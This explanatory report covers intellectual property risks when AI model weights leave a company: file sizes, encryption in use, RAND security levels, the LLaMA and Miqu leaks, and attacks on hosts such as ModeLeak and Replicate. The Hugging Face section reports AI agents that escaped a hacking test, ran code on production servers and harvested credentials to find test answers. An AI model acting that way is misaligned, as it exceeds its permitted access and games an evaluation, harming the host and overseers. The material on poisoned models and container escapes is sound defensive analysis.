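# Intellectual property risks of exporting trained AI models outside a company's own systems

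## What leaves a company when it exports a trained model

Exporting a trained AI model means putting a copy of it on machines that its maker does not control. Companies have ordinary reasons to do this. For example, a research partner wants to study the model, or a bank needs to run it in its own data centre because it will not let customer records leave. A phone app that has to work without a connection needs the model on the phone itself. Many firms also run their models on rented servers because they own no suitable ones. In this report, the "recipient" is the outside party that receives or hosts the copy.

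Some exported models are base models, general models that a developer has trained from scratch at great expense. Most businesses instead train somebody else's base model further on their own data, which produces a fine-tuned model. Both kinds embody money, data and know-how that the law may protect as intellectual property. But anyone who can run a model from readable files can also copy it, change it and pass it on.

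### The files and their sizes

A model consists almost entirely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers commonly publish or ship them in the safetensors format, which is little more than a list of named tables of numbers, split over several files if the model is large. A short configuration file describes the architecture (the number of layers and their width), and another file holds the tokenizer, which splits text into the word pieces the model works on. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, packs all of this into one file. Neither format has encryption or a licence check built in. Anyone who has the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model with free software.

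A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB when each weight is stored at 16 bits (two bytes). Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, shrinks the model to slightly over 35 GB at 4 bits, with some loss of quality. The loss is small enough that *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, advises companies to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of every weight.

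Fine-tuned models can be far smaller still, because the company can store only its changes to the base model. LoRA, the common method, leaves a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights (about 67 million) unchanged and learns two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, whose product is a full-sized correction to add to the original. The shared dimension, 16, is the rank. The two thin tables hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights. An illustrative model with 80 layers and four such corrections in each needs 320 pairs, so the whole adapter (the file of added weights) has about 84 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take about 168 MB, roughly 1/830 of the 140 GB model. An adapter is useless without its base model, but if the base model is public, a thief can download it and needs to steal only the 168 MB adapter, which is everything the company itself made.

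Over a one-gigabit connection, the 140 GB file takes about 19 minutes to copy, the 35 GB version under five minutes, and the adapter between one and two seconds. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who takes the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Withholding the configuration file would not help much, since a capable thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

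### Routes out, and who can take the model

| Route | Who controls the machine | Who could take a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy sent to a research or business partner | The partner | The partner, any of its staff who can open the files, an intruder in its network |
| Cloud host | The hosting company, often on servers it rents from another | The operator's staff, an intruder at the host or at one of its suppliers |
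| Customer's own data centre | The customer | The customer, its administrators, anyone who can reach the hardware, an intruder |
| Phone, laptop or other device | Each user | Any user who unpacks the app or reads the device's memory |
| Removable drive | Whoever is holding it | A courier, a thief or a finder, and then anyone at the receiving end |

A contract binds a recipient that has signed it and gives the owner somebody to sue. It does much less to restrain an individual employee of the recipient, such as the one at an early customer of the French developer Mistral who leaked the model known as Miqu in January 2024, and it does nothing to stop an intruder. An attacker may also get a copy through a seemingly legitimate request. RAND described how an adversary can invest in a company and then promote a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access.

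A model hosted in the cloud can depend on more companies than its owner realizes. Fireworks AI, an American start-up that hosts models for other businesses, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first disclosure, it reported no sign of access to customers' models. On 24 October, intruders used a breach at Fireworks' own cloud supplier to get into its development machines. By 10 November, as 林 (2026) reported in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Chinese-language news article, the company had confirmed that outsiders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. Incomplete weights may still be useful to a thief. Many large models consist of numerous sub-networks, only a few of which process any given word, and RAND warned that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from as little as a quarter of such a model.

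### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects a file on a disk, so someone who steals the drive without the key cannot read it. Encryption in transit protects the file as it crosses a network. Both are routine, but they offer little protection against a dishonest recipient, who needs the key to use the model.

Weights are hardest to keep encrypted while the model is running. To answer a question, the processor multiplies numbers that represent the question by the weights, layer after layer, and ordinary arithmetic needs the unencrypted values. The software therefore decrypts the weights into the machine's memory and keeps them there while the model runs. This is tolerable on the company's own server, where the company decides who can log in, but on the recipient's server an administrator can copy the memory or alter the program so that it writes the decrypted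 weights to a file. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers, would avoid the problem but requires vastly more computation. Confidential computing, in which part of the processor keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner, is more practical.

Everyday guidance has tended not to cover the encryption of model weights while they are in use. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organizations that deploy AI, lists controls for encrypting weights at rest and in transit, and the full table supplied with it adds backups, separate network segments, badge systems and guards. None of the encryption controls is for weights in use. That omission may be reasonable for a company running its own model on secured premises, but weights in use are the main exposure for an exported model.

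### Reading the weights and asking questions

A recipient who can read the weights has white-box access. It can run the model without usage fees or logs, train it further, remove its refusals, shrink it, or inspect its internal values while it runs. Someone who can only send questions and get answers has black-box access, and the owner of the server can record those questions, limit their number and close the account.

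The line between the two depends on what the interface allows. Some services return the probabilities behind each word as well as the word, or let customers fine-tune a model that they never see. RAND gave examples of how seemingly limited access can expose all of a model's weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, a program can copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. An engineer can also extract the weights through code that lets him run the model with his own loss function (the formula that scores a model's output during training). Keeping the files from the customer is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, unless somebody has checked what the interface gives out.

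Even strict black-box access allows imitation by distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs without needing a copy of the weights. In September 2026 the US signals-intelligence agency, the NSA, issued an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that disguised who was asking. Anthropic had already attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six, as eSecurity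 Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the activity but did not say it directed it, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The quality of such imitations is also debatable. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote in April that developers should have little confidence in models built this way, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies recommended that American developers detect suspicious use, alter their answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence. The first two steps require control of the server, so the owner cannot use them against a recipient that has its own copy of the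 weights and can distil from it indefinitely without being seen.

### RAND's baseline for a company's own systems

RAND's 2024 report is the usual starting point for securing weights inside the company that made them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights. It generally required evidence that an attack had been carried out in the real world, but made exceptions for newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely. The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorized code, misusing credentials, breaking the access control system, bypassing it, attacks specific to AI (including distillation), reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. One vector in the bypassing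 category is the existence of additional, less secure copies, and every exported model may be such a copy.

The researchers then defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Main protections for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks, access control, an access log |
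| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, 256-bit encryption in storage, keys in a key management system, a check on stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, at most 20 people able to copy them, no access for third-party services |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
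| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware that cannot output the weights |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less on the higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged SL5 unattainable at the time.

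Much of this protection stops at the company's boundary because it depends on the company's authority over its own staff, buildings and networks. At SL3, the company screens employees with access every six months, sweeps its premises for unauthorized devices and plants decoy copies that raise an alarm when opened. A recipient does none of this unless it agrees to, and the owner has little means of checking. RAND asks that any supplier with access to the weights match the company's own security, which in effect extends the company's protections to suppliers through contracts and inspections. But SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights at all, so a company that sends readable files to a partner or a host no longer meets any of the top three levels. Encryption in storage still protects the file after it leaves the company, until the recipient gets the key.

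Limiting how much data can leave a system also protects small models less than large ones. RAND, writing about frontier models of a terabyte or more, suggested that a company could let researchers run their own code on the weights if it capped the output, for example at 400 KB an hour. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take about 285 years, but the 35 GB model would take ten years and the 168 MB adapter under 18 days. The company could tighten the cap to the 1 percent of the model's size per year that RAND proposed, but for the adapter that would allow less than 2 MB of output a year, too little to work with. RAND conceded that the approach might fail if small models became dangerous enough to need guarding. A small fine-tuned model may be worth guarding for commercial reasons alone, and then the same objection applies.

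*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, applied the framework to the techniques and design know-how behind models and found 44 attack vectors. It rated leaks through people, such as casual conversations and conference talks, as a major risk that technical controls are not enough to prevent. It also noted that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so a company that exports a model may give away some of those methods too.

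In 2024, RAND considered five deployment settings, including on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model on its own hardware. It expected on-premises deployments at SL5 to use sealed devices that could run and fine-tune a model but never output its weights, though it knew of no such device. By 2026, RAND was more confident in its strategy. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described purpose-built facilities with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, meant to withstand advanced nation-states and buildable "today with proven technologies". RAND recommended them for national security and emergency response. Such a facility could in principle house an exported model if the recipient were willing to build one, but it would not help a company that is about to send its weights to a university laboratory or ship them in a phone app.

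## Copies given to researchers and early customers: the LLaMA and Miqu leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of base models, to approved outside researchers, and within about a week the files were on a public file-sharing network. Eleven months later, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked the Mistral model known as Miqu. In both cases, someone on the recipient's side leaked the model without needing to break into any system.

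### LLaMA: one week from announcement to leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest took about 21 days to train on 2,048 graphics processors (GPUs), or roughly a million GPU-hours. At the rental price at the time of $2 per GPU-hour, that final run alone would have cost about $2 million. The 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks and ran on a single GPU, so a leaked copy was useful even to people without a data centre.

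Meta invited applications for access to LLaMA from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, and decided them case by case (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Successful applicants received a download link, and the licence allowed only noncommercial research.

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, a download that users share directly with one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta would not tell reporters whether the files were genuine, but The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante had compared them with Meta's official copy and found that they matched.

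The leaker had accidentally left the personal download link from Meta in one of the torrent's files. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher known online as shawwn, found it while waiting for the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours to download. The link still worked, even for other people, and was much faster than the torrent. Presser publicized it, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. He took another 90 minutes to copy everything to Cloudflare, a hosting company with a service that did not charge for downloads. On llama-dl, the GitHub page he set up for the files, he gave their total size as about 235 GB. That almost exactly matches the size of the four models' combined 117.4 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the leak evidently included the whole family without any loss of quality.

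Meta's spokesperson conceded only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy. Meanwhile, Meta tried to have copies removed. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described an early takedown request against one user's GitHub page, and Clement Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, which GitHub applied to Presser's page and all of other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in all. But llama-dl was a script that downloaded the model from elsewhere, and the notice to GitHub could not remove the torrent.

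In a US Senate letter (2023) of 6 June about the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have expected the model to spread, given its "seemingly minimal protections". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used against a leak and how it had tracked copies since. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own machines instead, and requested answers by 15 June. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting that week.

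### Miqu: from an anonymous upload to the chief executive's confirmation

On or about 28 January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model to Hugging Face, and the same day an anonymous user posted the link on 4chan. The upload, *miqu-1-70b*, consisted of three GGUF files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, quantized to nominally 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight. The largest was about a third the size of a 16-bit copy. The uploader explained little beyond saying that prompts should use Mistral's format. Users guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". Some suspected that Mistral had staged the leak, because it had released its previous model, Mixtral, through a torrent.

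Within days another user, 152334H, converted the 5-bit file back to 16 bits. This could not restore the precision lost in quantization, but it made the model usable with ordinary training software. Hugging Face eventually listed 25 fine-tuned models and 50 merges (models made by combining the weights of several others) derived from this copy. 152334H had attached a licence that forbade merging, apparently without owning any rights in the model.

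Miqu became popular because it tested well. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly available model, in most early tests. Its most noticed result was on EQ-Bench, where only GPT-4 scored higher. EQ-Bench (Paech, 2023) measures emotional understanding with 60 questions in which a model predicts how strongly characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. Its scores have a 0.97 correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so Miqu's high score suggested general ability. The AI newsletter Smol AI gave that score as 83.5, and Second State, a software vendor, reproduced another tester's results on its blog.

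| Test | What it covers | Miqu's result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | Emotions of characters in dialogues | 83.5 | Smol AI |
| MT-bench | Conversation over several turns | Just behind Mistral Medium | Second State |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | About 61% | Second State |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 75.49% | 152334H, 16-bit copy |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 67.70% | 152334H, 16-bit copy |

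Mistral Medium was the best model Mistral sold at the time, and customers could use it only through the company's servers. Many users therefore concluded that Miqu was Mistral Medium.

On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized copy of an old model. The copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a model's owner or the recipient of a particular copy. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model.

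The leak therefore involved the rights of two companies. Mistral owned whatever its training had added, but it had started from weights that Meta had made and licensed. Meta had little secrecy to lose because it already offered Llama 2 for download, but it still had an interest in whether users of models derived from Llama 2 kept to its terms. The upload came with no licence. On a copied Hugging Face discussion page, one user asked whether Llama's restrictions applied to Miqu, and another replied that without a licence the model was proprietary and nobody could use it legally.

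In *Might consider attribution*, Mensch proposed an edit to the description on the upload page, and miqudev accepted it. Mensch did not publicly demand that Hugging Face take the model down. A later copy of the description, *miqu 70b*, has the words "Leaked from" above a large logo made of block characters, presumably Mensch's addition. In the replies to his proposal, one user asked Mistral to release the full-precision version "now that the cat is out of the bag". Another was furious at such requests, called the model stolen and said a games company in the same position would have sent takedown notices and possibly sued. The upload was still there about a year later.

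### What the companies could do afterwards

Meta disabled its own download link within hours. After that, like Mistral, it could only ask websites to remove copies, pursue the recipient, or let the matter go. Neither company could disable copies that other people had already downloaded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes the deliberate release of weights as irreversible, which is also true of a leak.

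Takedown notices make a model harder to find and put the owner's objection on record, but they mainly affect people who respect them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

Mensch gave no reason for leaving Miqu online, but a takedown would probably have achieved little. When one user in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)* asked for the model to be removed out of respect for Mistral, others promised to upload it again or share it by torrent. Mistral also depended on the goodwill of the developers who liked the model, and the joke about attribution did not reduce that goodwill.

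Both companies seem to have had a way of tracing the leak. Presser thought Meta could check which recipient it had given the leaked link to. Mistral's leaked model had a watermark, although Mensch did not say whether that was how he knew where the copy had come from. Tracing a leak gives the owner somebody to hold responsible under a contract or trade secret law, but it does not undo the leak. Meta refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge, and Mensch did not publicly name the customer or the employee.

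### Why vetting and licences did not prevent the leaks

Meta could vet applicants to confirm that they were real researchers, but it could hardly tell whether they believed that AI models should be public, and one person who did was enough for a leak. If each of *n* recipients independently has the same small probability *p* of leaking the model, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, this is about 10 percent for 100 recipients, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000. The real probabilities are unknown, but the senators had good reason to ask how many people Meta had approved.

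When the recipient is a company, *n* is the number of its employees and contractors who can reach the files, which may be much larger than the number of signed agreements. Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to about 40 companies because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described how members of a private chat group gained access, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The group only gained access to a model running on somebody else's servers, so Anthropic could in principle shut them out, an option Meta and Mistral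 did not have once the weights were public.

A licence deters people who expect the owner to find them and who have something to lose. The LLaMA leaker posted anonymously and may not have realized that the torrent contained an identifying link. The people who downloaded it had made no agreement with Meta. Presser acknowledged on llama-dl that using somebody else's private link might be illegal, but judged that Meta would not risk its reputation by suing. Mistral's agreement was presumably with its customer, not with the customer's employee who leaked the model. If Mensch was right that the employee acted out of enthusiasm, they may never have considered the legal risk.

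Neither company had an effective technical barrier to back up its terms. Meta's link worked for anyone who had it. A login requirement would have blocked Presser's shortcut, but the leaker already had the files and could still have made the torrent. Mistral's quantization, if anything, made the files easier to share and run, and Second State ran Miqu on a small computer in its office.

### The case for sharing anyway

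If researchers had used the model on Meta's machines, as the senators suggested, the weights would have stayed inside the company, but the research would have been somewhat more limited. Meta said it released LLaMA because few researchers could study large models closely, which slowed work on the models' biases and falsehoods. Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that having the full model allows research and testing that is harder to do on a closed system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that openly released weights let less wealthy groups replicate and build on existing models and let more people test them for vulnerabilities. This work benefits the public, and it also benefits the owner if outsiders find and fix its model's faults for free.

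Some evidence suggests that LLaMA stimulated research. Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) compared the weekly GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity rose by an estimated 40 to 140 percent after LLaMA's release, depending on the method and period. Habibi warned against reading this as firmly causal, because the field was very busy at the time (GPT-4 came out on 14 March) and there were no direct data on who was using LLaMA. The main estimates also leave out the first week after the release on 24 February, and the leak came at the end of that week. Nearly all of the measured increase therefore happened when anybody could download the models, so the leak may have contributed as much to it as Meta's approvals did.

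The leak caused Meta no obvious commercial loss. Fortune (2023) reported soon afterwards that the company would not give up its open research, and in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed much commercial use. Meta later counted more than 30 million downloads of LLaMA-based models. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should be made to release small models, states that Meta reported no measurable loss in its revenue from selling access to its models. This is weak evidence about the leak, because it concerns the whole LLaMA family, most of which Meta released on purpose, and because Meta was not selling the original LLaMA.

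Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat in June 2023 that LLaMA's availability had made little difference to the spread of the technology, because a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since released an even better model with 40 billion weights. The leak did clearer harm to trust. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that such leaks make companies more reluctant to share models with academics.

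Mistral had more to lose, because its business was selling access to models. It had opened its paid service only in December 2023, and sending early customers a working model was a way to win them before the service was ready. After the leak, Second State said Miqu was Mistral Medium and published instructions for readers to run it on their own computers. Mensch had confirmed only that Miqu was an old Mistral model, but its scores were close enough to Mistral Medium's to make it a plausible free substitute. Some potential customers may have used it that way, although the lack of a licence gave careful businesses a reason not to.

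The leak was also good advertising for Mistral. Mensch ended his statement by telling readers to "stay tuned", which VentureBeat took to mean that Mistral might soon match or exceed GPT-4. He could be relaxed about the leak of an old model because the company had made progress since training it. In Habibi's economic analysis, firms gain most from giving a model away when they have many products it can improve and rivals already have something nearly as good. That was true of Meta in 2023, but it isn't true of a small company that lives by selling one model fine-tuned on data its competitors lack.

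## Fine-tuned models held on other companies' platforms

In October 2022, NovelAI, which sold AI-written stories by subscription, had just added AI-drawn anime pictures from an image model it had fine-tuned itself. Within days of the launch, strangers were downloading that model for free. NovelAI had stored its files on other companies' platforms, as most software businesses do, but had not given a copy to a researcher or a customer. Storing a model on another company's platform is also a way of exporting it, even if nobody at the company that made it thinks of it like that.

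### NovelAI's stolen image model

NovelAI told its users that an intruder had broken into its GitHub repositories and what it called secondary repositories on 6 October 2022, and that the leak contained proprietary software and source code. It did not explain how the intruder got in. Read access to the repositories was enough to obtain usable models, because the model files worked as they were.

The files soon circulated as a torrent. They included several versions of the image model, NovelAI's program code and small add-on files that steered the pictures towards particular styles. NovelAI had made the model by training Stable Diffusion, a public base model, on a large collection of labelled anime drawings. Stable Diffusion has about a billion weights, so a copy takes up roughly 2 GB at 16 bits per weight and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in under 20 seconds. A home computer with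 a good graphics card could run it.

NovelAI's parent company, Anlatan, sent GitHub a takedown notice about a user whose pages linked to downloads of the leaked software and held a copy of Anlatan's backend system, called hydra. Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had caught the user distributing its model and development code. GitHub could remove the backend code, which it hosted on its own servers, but it could remove only the link to the model, as with Meta's notice against llama-dl.

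Hobbyists fine-tuned the stolen model and merged it with others. Many users believe that Anything V3, one of the most popular anime models of the following months, descends from it. Merging makes a model harder to pursue because the merged file no longer matches anything NovelAI made. NovelAI survived and has since replaced the stolen model with newer ones, but its technical lead lasted only a few days before anyone with a suitable computer could make similar pictures without a subscription. The thief also got the code, which could help a competitor run this model and build the next one.

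Keeping weights next to source code probably made matters worse. Programmers generally copy a whole repository to their own machines to work on it, so companies let many people read all of it. This makes sense for code that changes daily, but when the repository also holds weights, one stolen password or access token can expose the finished product.

### Model files that run code when loaded

An attacker may be able to get inside a platform that runs models for its customers by supplying a model, whereas the NovelAI intruder had to get past a login.

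Many model files, especially older ones, use pickle, a format for saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other Python functions, so loading a file from a stranger can run a malicious program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* described how such a program could give an attacker extra privileges on a shared platform and access to other customers' models.

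The safetensors format avoids this problem because it holds no code, but a host may still have to run code supplied by customers. A model with an unusual architecture may need its own program code. Some platforms also ask customers to upload a container, a package that holds the model and all the software around it, which the platform then runs. A host that accepts models from the public has to assume that some of them are hostile. How much damage a hostile model can do depends on what else the host lets it reach.

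### ModeLeak: one poisoned model and its neighbours

Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and running models. Each customer works in one or more "projects", which contain its models, stored data and the permissions for both. In November 2024, Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two flaws in Vertex AI that could expose every model a company had fine-tuned in a project.

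One flaw was in the tools for fine-tuning. Customers can automate their training on Vertex AI with custom jobs, which run code the customer supplies. According to SC Media, these jobs ran with the permissions of a "service agent", an account with very broad access that the platform uses for its own work. An attacker who could start a custom job, such as a junior employee or somebody with that employee's password, could therefore use the service agent's permissions. The researchers used this flaw to reach "all data services in the project" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024).

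An attacker could exploit the other flaw without having any account with the victim. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes an attacker who leaves a poisoned model in a public repository and waits for a company to try it. Companies routinely try public models, since most fine-tuning starts from somebody else's model. Once an employee had deployed the poisoned model, it could send the attacker the other fine-tuned models in the same project, along with their adapters. The account it ran under evidently had access to far more than that one model's files.

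The adapters may be the more attractive target because they are small. Unit 42 warned that a thief could use them to replicate a company's tuning, and that they might also expose sensitive information from the training data, which the next section covers. An adapter for a closed base model is worth much less to a thief. Vertex AI customers can tune both open and closed base models, and a company that tunes a closed one gets some protection because it never holds the whole product itself.

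The researchers reported a demonstration and did not identify any company that had lost models this way. Google fixed both flaws, but the broad permissions behind them have continued to create security problems on the platform. In later research, Unit 42 showed how an attacker could use an AI agent running on Vertex AI to attack a customer's entire Google Cloud environment. In response, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents, which helps customers who read it and change their settings.

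A third problem, made public in June 2026, was in the software that customers use to send models to Vertex AI. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reported that an outsider could hijack a company's upload and run code inside Google's serving infrastructure. The outsider needed only their own Google Cloud project and the identifier of the victim's project, which is often public. Unit 42, which also found this flaw, had seen no sign of anyone exploiting it. Google issued a fix, but each customer has to install the new version. Being careful about public repositories would not have helped, because the attack did not require the victim to choose a suspicious model.

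### Replicate and other shared hosts

The models exposed by ModeLeak belonged to the company that had deployed the poisoned model. In 2024 the cloud-security company Wiz found that a malicious model could also be used to access models belonging to other customers of the same host.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a flaw in Replicate, a company that runs models for developers who do not want to manage servers. An attacker needed only to run a malicious model on the platform to exploit it. Replicate's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* by nickstenning, traced the flaw to two design choices: customers' containers shared parts of a network, and internal messages were unencrypted. The Hacker News reported that, according to Wiz's researchers, an attacker could have sent questions to other customers' private models and intercepted users' prompts.

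This is only black-box access, but it could still hurt the owner. The attacker could use a model that was never meant for outsiders and might collect enough answers to distil it. The owner couldn't cut off the attacker by closing a customer account, because the attacker wouldn't have one. Intercepted prompts could also reveal what the owner's customers were using the model for.

Wiz told Replicate about the flaw in January 2024. Within 24 hours, Replicate had encrypted all of its internal traffic and removed the network privileges that the attack relied on. It found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Wiz wrote that the weaknesses it had found at AI hosts in recent months "could have led to the leakage of millions of private AI models and apps". That figure covers potential exposure across several hosts, and nobody is known to have taken those models. Wiz sells cloud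 security and so has some interest in reporting large numbers, but Replicate confirmed the flaw.

About a month before publishing its Replicate findings, Wiz described similar risks at Hugging Face, one in the shared servers that run customers' models and the other in the shared system that builds customers' software. Its researchers later published comparable work on SAP AI Core, a platform from the German software company SAP. TechTarget reported on a session in which the researchers showed how they had escaped from their own containers and moved through each service.

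Three unrelated hosts had much the same weakness, which suggests that it comes from the economics of the business. AI processors are expensive, and a host makes better use of them by running many customers' models on the same machines. Containers are a cheap way to keep those customers apart, but containers on one machine share its operating system, so a flaw in that system or a careless setting can let code escape its container. Virtual machines each have their own operating system, which makes them a stronger barrier, but they use more resources. Customers comparing prices cannot easily tell which kind of separation they are paying for.

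### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which stores companies' private models and datasets as well as public ones. The agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and were looking for the answers. They got in through a malicious dataset, without an insider or a stolen password. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that its software for processing uploaded datasets could be made to run code hidden in them. The agents collected credentials from one processing server and moved on to several internal clusters, or groups of servers.

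According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarizes Hugging Face's technical report of 27 July, the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July and stayed for about two and a half days. They reached one internal database, service credentials, a few code repositories and five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to read stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one stored secret that contained 136 keys. OpenAI also found that the agents had run code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

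None of these accounts lists a private model among the files that the agents read. That is reassuring for companies with models on the site, but it doesn't prove that private models were out of reach. Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with public models and datasets, but a thief can copy a model without altering it. The company also found no bulk extraction from its database on the servers it examined, but as Dubach pointed out, that doesn't mean nothing was taken. The agents' goal may largely explain why no private models are listed. They were searching for answers to a test, so they opened datasets that looked as if they contained some. A thief looking for fine-tuned models would have searched elsewhere with the same credentials, and it is unclear what those credentials would have given access to.

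The agents also gained write access to some of Hugging Face's software, although the company found no unauthorized change in anything it released. An intruder who can write to a repository, and not only read it, could replace a customer's stored model with a poisoned one, which the customer would then load on its own machines.

Customers first heard about the intrusion on 16 July, three days after Hugging Face had cut off access. The company said it was still working out whether the intruders had affected any customer's data and would contact those affected directly. It advised everyone to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The detailed report came eleven days later, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A company with a valuable private model on the site therefore had to decide what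 to do before it could know whether the intruders had accessed it.

The autumn breach at Fireworks AI, in which outsiders accessed some customers' weights, also exposed conversations. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, warned that intruders had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of its customers' workspaces. Such a leak harms privacy, and a large enough collection of a model's questions and answers could also be used to distill the model. A host that keeps transcripts may therefore be storing a partial substitute for the model alongside the model.

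### Protecting a model on somebody else's platform

Five measures would have helped in at least some of these cases. The table gives a rough judgement of each, assuming the company or its host had applied it properly.

| Measure | NovelAI | ModeLeak | Replicate | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation between customers | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Narrow permissions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
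| Keys held by the customer | Yes, for the weights | Partly | No | Partly |
| Scanning of uploads | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Logs of model downloads | For detection | For detection | No | For detection |

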